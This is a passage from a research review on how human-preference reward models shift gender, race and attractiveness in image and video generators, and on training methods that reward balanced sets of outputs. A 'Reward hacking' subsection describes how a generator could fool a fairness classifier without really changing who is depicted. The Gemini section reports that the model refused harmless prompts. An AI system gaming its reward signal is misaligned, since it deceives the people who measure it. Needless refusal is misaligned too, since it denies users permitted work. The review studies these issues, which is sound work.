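With real photographs, the predictor usually scored the unaltered image higher than the edited versions. Changing the brightness of the background lowered the score about as much as changing that of the skin, so the editing itself was apparently responsible. Xu makes no claim about preferences between racial groups because skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race.

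### Video models before and after tuning

Cai and colleagues compared two video models with versions that other developers had tuned on human preferences. InstructVideo is ModelScope tuned with HPSv2.0, and T2V-Turbo-V1 is VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that match videos to text.

The gender score is based on prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender. It is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The ethnicity results come from prompts about "a person", with ten videos for each of the 42 actions. Diversity is the chance that two videos of the same action show people from different groups, which would be 0.86 if all seven groups were equally common. The two percentage columns are calculated from the published scores.

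| Model | Gender score | Men | White over-representation, as published | White people | Ethnic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.48 | 74% | 0.77 | 97% | 0.054 |
| InstructVideo (tuned) | 0.53 | 76% | 0.78 | 98% | 0.027 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.69 | 89% | 0.125 |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 (tuned) | 0.83 | 92% | 0.64 | 89% | 0.112 |

Both tuned models showed more men, although only the second increase was statistically significant. That increase was largest for prompts about "a Black person", where the share of men rose from 81% to 90%. Diversity fell in both pairs, but neither change was significant.

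The published scores for White over-representation rise slightly in the first pair and fall in the second. The fall seems to be an artefact of the score, which subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share. Cai and colleagues define the equal share as one seventh, but their scores are consistent only with one divided by the number of groups that appeared in the videos. Five groups appeared in VideoCrafter-2's videos and four in T2V-Turbo-V1's, which no longer included any Black people. The equal share therefore rose from 20% to 25%, which lowered the score even though the number of videos showing White people barely changed, from 374 of 420 before tuning to 373 after. The study's significance test for this fall appears to have the same problem.

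The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences. T2V-Turbo-V1 is distilled, meaning its developers trained it to imitate a slower model in fewer steps. VCM-VC2, a distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 with no reward training, had a gender score of 0.80. More than half of the rise from 0.76 to 0.83 may therefore come from distillation.

The base models already showed mostly men before tuning, although the videos in WebVid-10M, a dataset used to train them, showed slightly more women than men for the same actions. Cai and colleagues suggest that this bias toward men comes from the image generators that the video models build on.

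### Tuning with one reward model at a time

In a cleaner experiment, the researchers fine-tuned VCM-VC2 with each reward model separately. As in Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method, they backpropagated from the finished frames to the generator's weights, here using the gradient of the reward. They trained for 200 steps, combining the reward with the usual training loss on real videos.

| VCM-VC2 tuned with | Gender score | Men | White over-representation, as published | White people | Ethnic diversity |
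|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 0.80 | 90% | 0.64 | 89% | 0.143 |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | 0.37 | 87% | 0.126 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | 0.43 | 93% | 0.098 |
| PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | 0.68 | 88% | 0.147 |

The gender results are good evidence that the choice of reward model matters, since the starting model and the training method were the same. The reward model that scored men higher made the videos more male, and the two that tended to score women higher made them much more balanced.

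Such slight preferences for women had surprisingly large effects. Optimization can turn a small but consistent difference in reward into a large change in group shares, as the tilting formula in the previous section shows. These models may also prefer women more strongly in video frames than in the FLUX images. The study didn't tune a generator with plain CLIP, which would have shown whether the shift depends on preference training.

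The changing baseline also affects the published ethnicity scores. After tuning with HPSv2.1, the share of White people rose from 89% to 93%, even though the score for White over-representation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Neutral prompts produced only White and Middle Eastern people after tuning with either version of HPS. None of the changes in diversity was statistically significant.

Tuning also made each person's apparent gender more stable. The share of videos with the same gender label in every sampled frame rose from 88.5% before tuning to 98.3% with HPSv2.0. This is a technical improvement, but it also removes some of the flickering in apparent gender that might have made a stereotyped video look wrong.

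*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar shift towards women in an image model trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. It warns that neutral prompts may produce "overly feminized representations", but gives no numbers.

### Preference data designed to reverse the bias

If biased preference data can skew a generator, data with the opposite bias might correct it. Cai and colleagues used their FLUX images to build 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. In one dataset, they marked the woman as preferred in every pair, and in the other, the man. They added about 538,000 HPDv2 image pairs without faces, trained a reward model on each dataset, and then tuned VCM-VC2 with each reward model.

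The reward model that scored men higher raised the share of men from 90% to 98%. The one that scored women higher lowered it to 65%, ranging from 55% for East Asian people to 70% for Black people. HPSv2.1 had brought the share closer to even, at 61%, though it was not designed to do so.

The researchers chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's existing bias. But a reward that ignores gender should leave the odds roughly unchanged, which would preserve the bias rather than reinforce it. A reward that always favours women also has no target share, so the 65% depends on the strength of the reward and the length of training, and more training could push the share past an even split.

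Cai and colleagues suggest searching for a mixture of the two datasets that gives balanced videos, but they didn't test one. The right mixture would probably differ between actions, because the reward that favoured women affected some actions more than others, with strong shifts towards women for baking, sleeping and sweeping.

### Optimizing the starting noise

*Bias at the End of the Score* measured the influence of reward models on images without changing the generator's weights. It used ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise from which an image starts. If G(ε, p) is the image that the generator makes from noise ε and prompt p, each step changes the noise by

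ε ← ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)].

R is the reward model's score, λ sets its weight, K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, and η is the step size. The researchers ran 100 steps on three fast image generators.

To study race, the researchers needed starting images of people from different groups, using prompts that mentioned only an occupation. They searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "a doctor", then optimized that noise for a higher reward score. After optimization with HPS or ImageReward, two of the reward models, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black people as White. Across all non-White groups, it labelled 89% as White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. People initially labelled White nearly always kept that label.

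These generators rarely draw people like those in the starting images unless asked, so almost any disturbance might have returned the images to the generator's default. As a check, the optimization was also run in reverse from the same images, to lower the score instead of raising it. This preserved the non-White groups much better, which suggests that the rewards themselves were shifting the images towards White faces.

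The exact percentages are less certain. The reward weights were ReNO's defaults, so the gap between HPS and CLIP may partly reflect how strongly ReNO applied each reward. The racial labels came from a CLIP-based classifier, which may have mislabeled some changes in style as changes in race.

A second test measured portrayal bias using prompts that stated the person's gender and described ordinary scenes, such as someone eating pizza or holding a book. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier marked as at least mildly sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

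To find the cause, the researchers scored sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". This conflicts with Cai and colleagues' finding that both versions of HPS scored White people below average. The two studies used different images and prompts, so HPS may have no fixed racial preference.

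### What this implies for fine-tuned models

Noise optimization improves one image at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and has to raise the average score over many prompts and random starts, often while staying close to the original model. The 80% figure therefore shows the direction in which a reward shifts images, but not how many people a fine-tuned model would depict differently.

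The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed on race. In the video experiment, tuning with HPS changed the share of White people by only a few points, but that share was already 89% and had little room to rise, and several smaller groups disappeared.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) fine-tuned a face generator with PickScore and compared 1,000 images made from the same random starts before and after tuning. The faces became younger and more female, and non-White faces often became White. Faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5 also became younger and more female when it was tuned with HPSv2.1. Training a generator's weights with a reward model can therefore cause similar demographic changes, although their size will depend on the generator and the training method.

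### The preference for attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues also tested whether people rate an image as better when it shows a more attractive face. They asked 47 participants to rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs reduced the risk that a more attractive face ranked higher because a generator had rendered it better.

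Participants tended to rank real faces higher when they found them more attractive, whether they were asked about "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", though the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

The researchers then looked for the same preference in reward models. They used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat", one at a time in 100 face photographs. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30. ImageReward's raters were told to judge fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, which fits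 the finding that wording matters.

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlations for either control, CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. CLIP is a good control because HPSv2.1 and PickScore started from it. The predictor is a poorer control because it appears to have learned from human preferences. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced its training data to people's aesthetic ratings, mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, whereas Mannering and colleagues treat it as a model that wasn't trained on human preferences. The predictor's result suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always produce a preference for attractiveness, perhaps because those raters were judging many kinds of pictures.

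The researchers also tested two other explanations for the correlation between scores and attractiveness. Changing the caption that accompanied each face didn't remove the correlation, except for ImageReward with detailed captions. The editing software might also have drawn attractive faces better, so the researchers scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, a reward model trained partly on real images. Its scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two separate datasets.

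This preference can override a user's request. When ReNO used HPSv2.1 to optimize images of "an unattractive face" from the generator PixArt-α, their average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with three different face prompts, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male.

A preference for attractiveness could therefore change demographic shares even if raters had no separate preference about gender or age. It could also change racial shares, since the image generators that Alvero and colleagues tested drew White faces as more attractive than Black ones.

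Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting the reward to S + β₀A + β₁, where S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose β₀ and β₁ to make the new score nearly independent of attractiveness while keeping it as close as possible to the original. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't train a generator with the adjusted score, so its effect on demographic shares in generated images is unknown. The adjustment also relies on an attractiveness predictor that is itself biased.

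### Where the preferences come from

Raters' tastes best explain the attractiveness effect. People showed the preference directly, and it also appeared in reward models trained on human choices but not in CLIP.

The cause of HPSv2.0's preference for men is less clear. It appeared only after training on HPDv2, so CLIP can't be the main source. But the raters may not have preferred men, because HPDv2 compares images from generators of different quality. Suppose that images from generator A beat those from generator B 80% of the time, regardless of the gender shown. If A draws men 80% of the time and B draws them 50% of the time, images of men will win 68% of their comparisons with images of women. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to prefer men even though the raters ignored gender.

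Using only pairs from the same generator would reduce this problem. A stronger test would be to show raters images made from the same prompt that match in quality and differ only in the gender of the person shown. The pairs in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic weren't matched this way, so a gender skew in their ratings could come from either raters' taste or an unbalanced set of candidate images.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor has a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues found that a common quality threshold disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. The raters may have preferred pictures of women, or more of those pictures may have been professional photographs. Whatever the reason, a generator trained on the filtered images would start with different group proportions from one trained on the unfiltered set, and its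 outputs could then become candidates in the next preference dataset.

Bias inherited from CLIP probably explains part of the racial effect. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, optimizing for CLIP alone turned 36% of the non-White people White, and CLIP generally ranked photographs of Black people last. But ImageReward, which is built on a different image-and-text model called BLIP, had a much larger effect, so CLIP can't be the only source. CLIP and BLIP could still have learned similar associations from web images.

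## Training with rewards for a balanced set of outputs

A reward that scores one output at a time can't measure whether a generator's outputs are balanced, so several research groups have tried training methods that score a set of outputs together.

### Why one image is not enough

Onoda and colleagues prove the point as part of their work on MultiMaxPO, a reinforcement learning method for image generators. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one group, and group d has probability q_d. The reward for a set of k images is the number of different groups in it. Group d appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q_d)^k, so the expected reward is

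Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k].

For k = 1, this sum is 1 whatever the shares, because one image shows one group. For any larger k, Onoda and colleagues show that the expected reward is highest exactly when all groups have equal shares.

For the lawyers with k = 2, if women's share is q, two pictures show both genders with probability 2q(1 − q), so the expected number of genders is 1 + 2q(1 − q). This is 1.30 when 18% of the lawyers are women, 1.50 when half are, and 1.30 again when 82% are, so the expected reward is highest at an even split.

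The same expression equals 1.5 − 2(q − 0.5)², which is the squared gap from the relax loss with its sign reversed. With two groups and sets of two, maximizing coverage under a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as minimizing the relax loss for an even target. Like minimizing the relax loss, it stops slightly short of the target, at about 48% women with the penalty weight of 0.05 that Onoda and colleagues use. An attribute classifier assigns the group labels, and no human rater is involved. These methods use the algorithms of human-feedback training for distribution calibration.

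Larger sets give rare groups more weight. With k = 5, a small increase in a group's share raises the expected reward about 38 times as much when the group makes up 1% of outputs as when it makes up 60%.

A developer who wants unequal shares can give each group its own weight in the sum. For two groups and k = 2, the best shares are proportional to the weights, so weights of 41 and 59 would give 41% women. With k = 5, the same weights would give about 48%, because the best shares are closer to equal for larger sets. Onoda and colleagues tried unequal weights only in a simulation.

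### Comparing sets instead of single pairs

An earlier approach kept the form of DPO, which trains on a preferred and a rejected output, and replaced each output with a set. In the version by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, called mDPO, the loss is

−log σ( β · A_w − β · A_l ),

where A_w is the average of log(p_θ(y)/p(y)) over the preferred set, and A_l is the same average over the rejected set.

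To build the preferred sets, they prompted for six images of each occupation, one for every combination of three races and two genders. The rejected sets were Stable Diffusion 1.5's ordinary images of the same occupation. The prompts determined which set was preferred, so these preferences did not come from raters either.

They trained on 40 occupations and tested on 10 others. Their score is the chance that two images of the same occupation show people from different groups. The highest possible score is 0.50 for gender and 0.67 for three races.

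| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO, single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

For gender, mDPO's result corresponds to the typical split changing from 94/6 to 77/23. But plain fine-tuning on the balanced images achieved about 85% of this improvement, so most of the benefit came from the data, not from comparing sets.

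DPO with single pairs also did surprisingly well. Half of its preferred images showed women, but hardly any of its rejected ones did. In the lawyer example, if half of the preferred images and 18% of the rejected ones show women, the image of the woman is preferred in 82% of the pairs that contain one woman and one man. Thousands of pairs built this way therefore carry information about balance, even though a single pair doesn't.

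The mDPO loss also has a weakness that the coverage reward avoids. Suppose every preferred set is half women and every rejected set is 18% women. The difference A_w − A_l is then 0.32 times the gap between women's and men's log-ratios. Widening that gap always lowers the loss, even after women pass 50% of outputs, because the formula only averages each image's separate score. The final share of women therefore depends on when training stops and on any other terms in the loss. A variant called mIPO aims for a fixed gap instead, which gives it a definite optimum, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on text. There, training with sets of five spread Llama 3 8B's stories more evenly over genres than training with single pairs, with a KL divergence from equal shares of 0.050 compared with 0.125. They did not test either method on demographic bias in text.

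In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) developed a similar method for SDXL. They too built the winning sets by naming groups in the prompt, rather than sampling sets and asking people to choose the most balanced one. Almost no sampled set would have been close to balanced, because SDXL generated 6 women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers. They used a face detector and a classifier to remove unclear images, such as astronauts wearing helmets. Training then takes the images one at a time, raising the probability of images from winning sets and lowering the probability of images from losing sets.

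The evaluation used 100 new prompts with 100 images each. PopAlign reduced the discrepancy score, the distance between the measured and target shares, from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. The gender split went from about 80/20 to 63/37. Fine-tuning on the winning images alone left scores of 0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race, and it lowered the prompt-match score from 28.2 to 21.3, while PopAlign kept it at 28.2. SDXL trained with ordinary DPO still had a race discrepancy of 0.642, which PopAlign reduced to 0.331.

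Li and colleagues also showed people sets of five images, and these raters generally judged PopAlign's sets fairer than SDXL's and about equal in quality. These judgements of whole sets were made after training and did not influence the model. Li and colleagues considered using human annotators to build the training sets, which could cover identities that the classifier misses, but found this too expensive.

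### Counting the groups in a batch

Fair-GRPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, scores the images a model has just made instead of relying on a fixed dataset. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for one prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The steps are:

1. Generate N = 20 images for a prompt and label each one by gender, race and age.
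2. If n of the N images belong to a group, give each of them the reward log((N − n)/n).
3. For attributes with more than two groups, subtract the average of this value over the groups, so that all rewards are zero when the counts are equal. Cap each reward at 5 and −5.
4. Add up each image's rewards for gender, race and age.
5. Subtract the running average reward for that prompt, divide by the standard deviation, and update the model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

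If a batch contains 16 men and 4 women, each picture of a woman gets a reward of log(16/4) = 1.39 and each picture of a man gets −1.39. The average reward over the batch is −0.83 and the standard deviation is 1.11. If the running average and standard deviation had these same values, each picture of a woman would have a weight of +2.0 in the model's update and each picture of a man would have a weight of −0.5.

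Chen and colleagues trained only for equal shares, but for other targets they suggest the reward log(N·t/n), where t is the group's target share. With a target of 41% women, each picture of a woman in the same batch would get a reward of 0.72, and each picture of a man −0.30.

On its developers' HoloFair benchmark, Fair-GRPO raised the overall score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.68 and that of version 1.5 from 0.66 to 0.79. The score combines diversity under neutral prompts with diversity under the hardest trait prompts. With version 3.5, images matched the prompts slightly better, but the aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.79 to 5.76.

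The results are uneven across traits. The table gives the share of the less common gender in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, calculated from the published entropy scores.

| Trait in the prompt | Base model | Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.5% | 9% |
| Intelligent | 2.5% | 9% |
| Poor | 15% | 27% |
| Professional | 27% | 21% |
| Successful | 8% | 5.5% |

Gender balance worsened for "professional" and "successful", and about nine in ten people generated for each of "aggressive" and "intelligent" still had the same gender. Chen and colleagues trained on neutral prompts, where the base model's gender balance was already nearly perfect, so training may have had little gender imbalance to correct. The method also balances each attribute separately, so it could leave combinations such as elderly Black women as rare as before.

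### Crediting the clearest example of each group

MultiMaxPO works from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. For each group, it takes the highest score in the set, and the set's reward is the sum of these maximum scores. An image earns credit only if removing it would lower one of them. Here is a set of three pictures of lawyers:

| Picture | Score for "woman" | Score for "man" | Credit |
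|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Without A, the best score for "woman" would fall from 0.95 to 0.20, so A's reward is 0.75. Without B, the best score for "man" would fall only to 0.80, and removing C would not change either score.

In training, the program generates 16 images per prompt and averages each image's credit over many subsets of those images. Each subset contains as many images as there are groups, since a smaller one could not include every group. The program then subtracts a baseline, so an image that repeats a well-covered group can get negative credit. Finally, it scales the credits for each group to a common size and adds them up.

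When each set contains one image and there are two gender categories, the scaled credits for "woman" and "man" cancel exactly. When Onoda and colleagues ran this version, the model did not change, as their proof predicts.

### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for "a person" in different styles and settings, and tested it by generating 16 images for each of 200 occupations. They used CLIP for the training reward and did not use the vision-language model or FairFace in training. The table gives the Fairness Score over five racial categories, where 1 means equal shares. PickScore estimates how human raters might judge image quality, and the last column shows how well each image matches its prompt.

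| Method | CLIP | Vision-language model | FairFace | PickScore | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 | 0.731 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| GRPO, each image scored alone | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, count-based reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
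| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

The count-based row is Onoda's re-creation of the Fair-GRPO reward, not Chen's original system. FairImagen, which edits the prompt's embedding, and Weak Guidance, which steers the image during generation, need no training. Onoda and colleagues ran both at the settings that gave the best balance, so milder settings would probably have reduced image quality and prompt match less. Weak Guidance's outputs were nearly as balanced as MultiMaxPO's, so image quality is the trained model's clearest advantage. Training took about 20 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s and does not slow generation.

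MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score for the ten combinations of race and gender from 0.530 to 0.746, compared with 0.592 for the count-based reward and 0.707 for Weak Guidance.

Onoda and colleagues suggest that counting does worse because it discards partial evidence. If the classifier labels no image in a batch "Indian", a count-based reward can't favor the image that came closest. This can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of the count-based method that used the classifier's probabilities did no better, with FairFace scores of 0.576 and 0.557. MultiMaxPO also scales each group's credit separately, which may keep the common groups from outweighing the rare ones, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of that step.

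A Fairness Score of 0.771 still leaves a considerable imbalance. According to FairFace, the share of White people fell from 57% to 27% and the share of Black people rose from 3% to 8%, against a target of 20% for each group.

The score also pools the images from all 200 occupations, and the results within each occupation are much weaker. All five groups appeared in only 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9% for the base model, whereas a perfectly balanced generator would show all five in 86%. A generator that had MultiMaxPO's overall shares for every occupation would do so in roughly 65% of batches. The images for many occupations must therefore still heavily favour some groups, with these imbalances partly cancelling out in the total. This is odd for a method designed to cover every group in a small set, but it may be because training used prompts for "a person" and none that named an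 occupation.

### Other prompts and another model

MultiMaxPO's advantage over the count-based reward was smaller when the test prompts used different wording. On three other templates, such as "a candid photo of" a person at work, its FairFace score was 0.06 to 0.08 higher, compared with a gap of 0.21 in the main test.

Training for gender alone made an already balanced model less balanced. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's gender score, measured by CLIP, fell from 0.986 to 0.935 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.746 with the count-based reward. Reward scaling may partly explain the larger fall. A batch of 11 men and 9 women is normal for a balanced model, and its raw rewards are only 0.20 and −0.20. But Onoda's version divides them by the batch's standard deviation, which turns them into about +1.1 and −0.9, so a chance imbalance has a strong effect on training.

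The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, an image model from another developer. The FairFace score for race rose from 0.387 to 0.581 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.474 with the count-based reward. For the ten combinations, MultiMaxPO raised the score from 0.416 to 0.523. Image quality stayed about the same. Each training step used an eighth as many images as on Stable Diffusion, which may partly explain the smaller gains.

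Gender balance on FLUX did not improve at first. The base model drew women 91% of the time for the training prompts, so the reward pushed it towards men. But 65% of the people it drew for the test occupations were already men. MultiMaxPO left that figure unchanged, and the count-based reward raised it to 71%. When Onoda and colleagues trained on 200 other occupations instead, the gender score rose from 0.705 to 0.795. A developer therefore needs training prompts for which the model's outputs are skewed in the same direction as they will be for users' requests.

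### Reward hacking

A generator could hack a fairness reward by changing the classifier's output without changing the people in the images as intended. For example, it could learn to produce a hairstyle or skin texture that makes the classifier output "woman" for a face most viewers would call a man's.

The HoloFair score rose steadily along with the training reward, so Chen and colleagues conclude that Fair-GRPO avoided this problem. The evidence is weak because both numbers come from the same classifier.

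They also rely on the KL penalty to prevent reward hacking. In practice, this penalty measures how far the tuned model's noise predictions are from the base model's, so it discourages large changes to the picture but would barely penalize a small change that flips the classifier's label. When Onoda and colleagues removed the penalty from MultiMaxPO in a single run, the FairFace score rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.792, and PickScore did not change. The penalty therefore seems to have had little effect at the strength they used.

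The evidence that MultiMaxPO made real changes is stronger, because FairFace and the vision-language model also measured large improvements. Increasing the set size from 5 to 13 raised only CLIP's score, from 0.664 to 0.703, so the researchers chose the smaller size despite its lower reward.

The three evaluators also agreed with each other more often after training. For race, Cohen's kappa rose to between 0.49 and 0.56, from at most 0.45 for the base model. Onoda and colleagues take this as a sign that training on CLIP's scores had not made the evaluators diverge. But agreement may also have risen because the model learned to draw more typical-looking members of each group, who would be easier for every classifier to label. MultiMaxPO could encourage this because it gives the most credit to the image that best matches CLIP's descriptions of each group, which include "a portrait of a dark-skinned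 Black person". Such a change would improve the group shares but narrow how each group looks, a form of portrayal bias that none of the scores would detect.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that penalizes some faults, such as garbled text, by inspecting a single image, and detects gradual drift by comparing the tuned model's image with the base model's image for the same prompt. This comparison could help detect exaggerated features, but the base model's prompt would also have to name the group, since otherwise the two images would often show people of different groups. Human raters could make the same comparison on a few hundred pairs of images. Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

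## Side effects on accuracy, context and other groups

A model can meet its demographic target and still produce inaccurate output, because some prompts have a factually correct answer. An image generator corrected to show equal numbers of men and women may draw half of all popes as women, although every pope has been a man. Meeting the target can also make a model overlook differences that matter, or change an attribute that the correction was not meant to affect.

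### The Gemini image generator

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, it stopped the feature from drawing people. Users had received pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Fact-or-Fair*).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable", according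 to Michigan Public (2024).

Raghavan didn't explain whether the tuning changed the model's weights, rewrote users' prompts or did both, so the case isn't evidence against any particular method. It does show that the same target isn't right for every prompt. By Google's standard, "someone walking a dog" should produce a range of people, while a prompt that names a group or a historical setting should produce what it describes.

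A program can't tell from the base model's group shares whether an imbalance reflects a real rule or a stereotype. If the model draws only male popes and only female nurses, both results are equally far from an even split. The program needs outside knowledge, such as the Catholic Church's rule that popes must be men, to distinguish the two.

### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much such corrections reduce accuracy. They built 756 test items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each item names a historical event and a role in it, and records which groups took part and which was the largest. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and to label the groups from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the items and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

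The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of representative people in each role, with and without an instruction to be diverse. FairFace then labelled every face with one of seven racial groups. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race when the instruction asked for people from diverse racial groups. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the number of groups in the picture minus the number that took part.

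| Prompt | Main-group score | Groups correctly shown or left out | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction added an average of about 0.6 wrong labels per picture, out of seven. The fall in the main-group score is larger than it looks, because that score also counts all seven labels. If an event had one main group and the picture showed a different one, five labels would still match and the score would be 71%. A five-point fall therefore means that the main group became wrong in nearly a fifth of the pictures. By the same measure, DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without the instruction.

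Some of the baseline error probably comes from the classifier. If FairFace mislabels 5% of faces, a picture of 12 people from one group has a 46% chance of appearing to include someone from another group. Mislabeling affects pictures made with and without the instruction, so it casts less doubt on the difference between them.

For DALL-E 3, the study reports an average relative increase of 182% in the divergence from real diversity levels. The individual increases were 50% and 63% for race and more than 300% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because the baseline was close to zero. They may also contain a mistake, since DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have the same four published gender scores for one instruction, so the race results are a better guide to the size of the problem.

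Wan and colleagues propose a fix in which a language model works out who took part in the event, from its own knowledge or from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and adds this to the image prompt. Both versions did better than the diversity instruction alone, and the retrieval version also beat the baseline for race. However, retrieval used the same search procedure that had supplied the correct answers, which may explain part of its advantage.

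Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. It nearly restored baseline accuracy for race in the table but left gender accuracy at 70.0%, compared with 78.4% without any instruction. In some cases the model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part but still went on to include a plan for adding women.

### Too little diversity and too much

A generator that never diversifies its images would score well on a test that contains only historical events. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, therefore used 20 open prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai", and generated 100 images for each. Their precision score falls when a model shows groups that don't fit the prompt, and their recall score falls when it leaves out groups that do. A model that draws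 only men would lose recall on "CEO" but no precision on "pope".

In 2025, too little diversity was still a more common fault than unsuitable diversity. Eight of the nine generators tested, including DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3, rarely added unsuitable groups, but most left out many that belonged. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the best recall and the best combined score but also made the most inappropriate changes.

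The researchers also compared three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One added a random gender and race to every prompt, which raised diversity but also altered how popes were depicted. The other two first had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about what the person's face would look like several times, then used a majority vote to decide which attributes the prompt left open. The one that wrote the chosen attributes into the prompt had the best precision and recall. This suggests that much of the damage in such cases can be avoided, at least on prompts as clear as these.

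The labels for less clear prompts are open to dispute, because a picture of someone in a role need not match the people who have held it. The benchmark treats "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, but a novelist might want a picture of a future president. It even lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race.

Huang and colleagues approached the conflict mathematically. Suppose a model answers questions with k options and is right a fraction a of the time. The evenness of its answers, measured by normalized entropy, can then be at most

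−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four racial groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.31 for evenness, and a model that is always right scores zero.

The proof applies only when the same answers have to be both accurate and even across groups. The researchers' own test, which draws on 19 US statistics, uses separate questions for the two requirements. Some are factual, such as which group has the highest rate of a disease, and others are about individuals, such as which of four people is most likely to have shoplifted. A model can answer the factual questions correctly and still refuse to guess a person's conduct from their race, but it is hard for the model to recognize which kind of question it faces.

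That distinction is difficult to apply to pictures. The factual prompt for image generators was to produce a portrait of a person representing the highest or lowest value of a statistic. But a larger group with a lower rate can have more cases than the group with the highest rate, so a portrait of someone from either group could be reasonable.

### Differences that matter

Language models can make a related mistake when they answer questions. A model that treats all differences between groups as bias may deny, for instance, that the US military draft has applied only to men. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that most bias tests encourage such errors. A model could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed by ignoring group membership.

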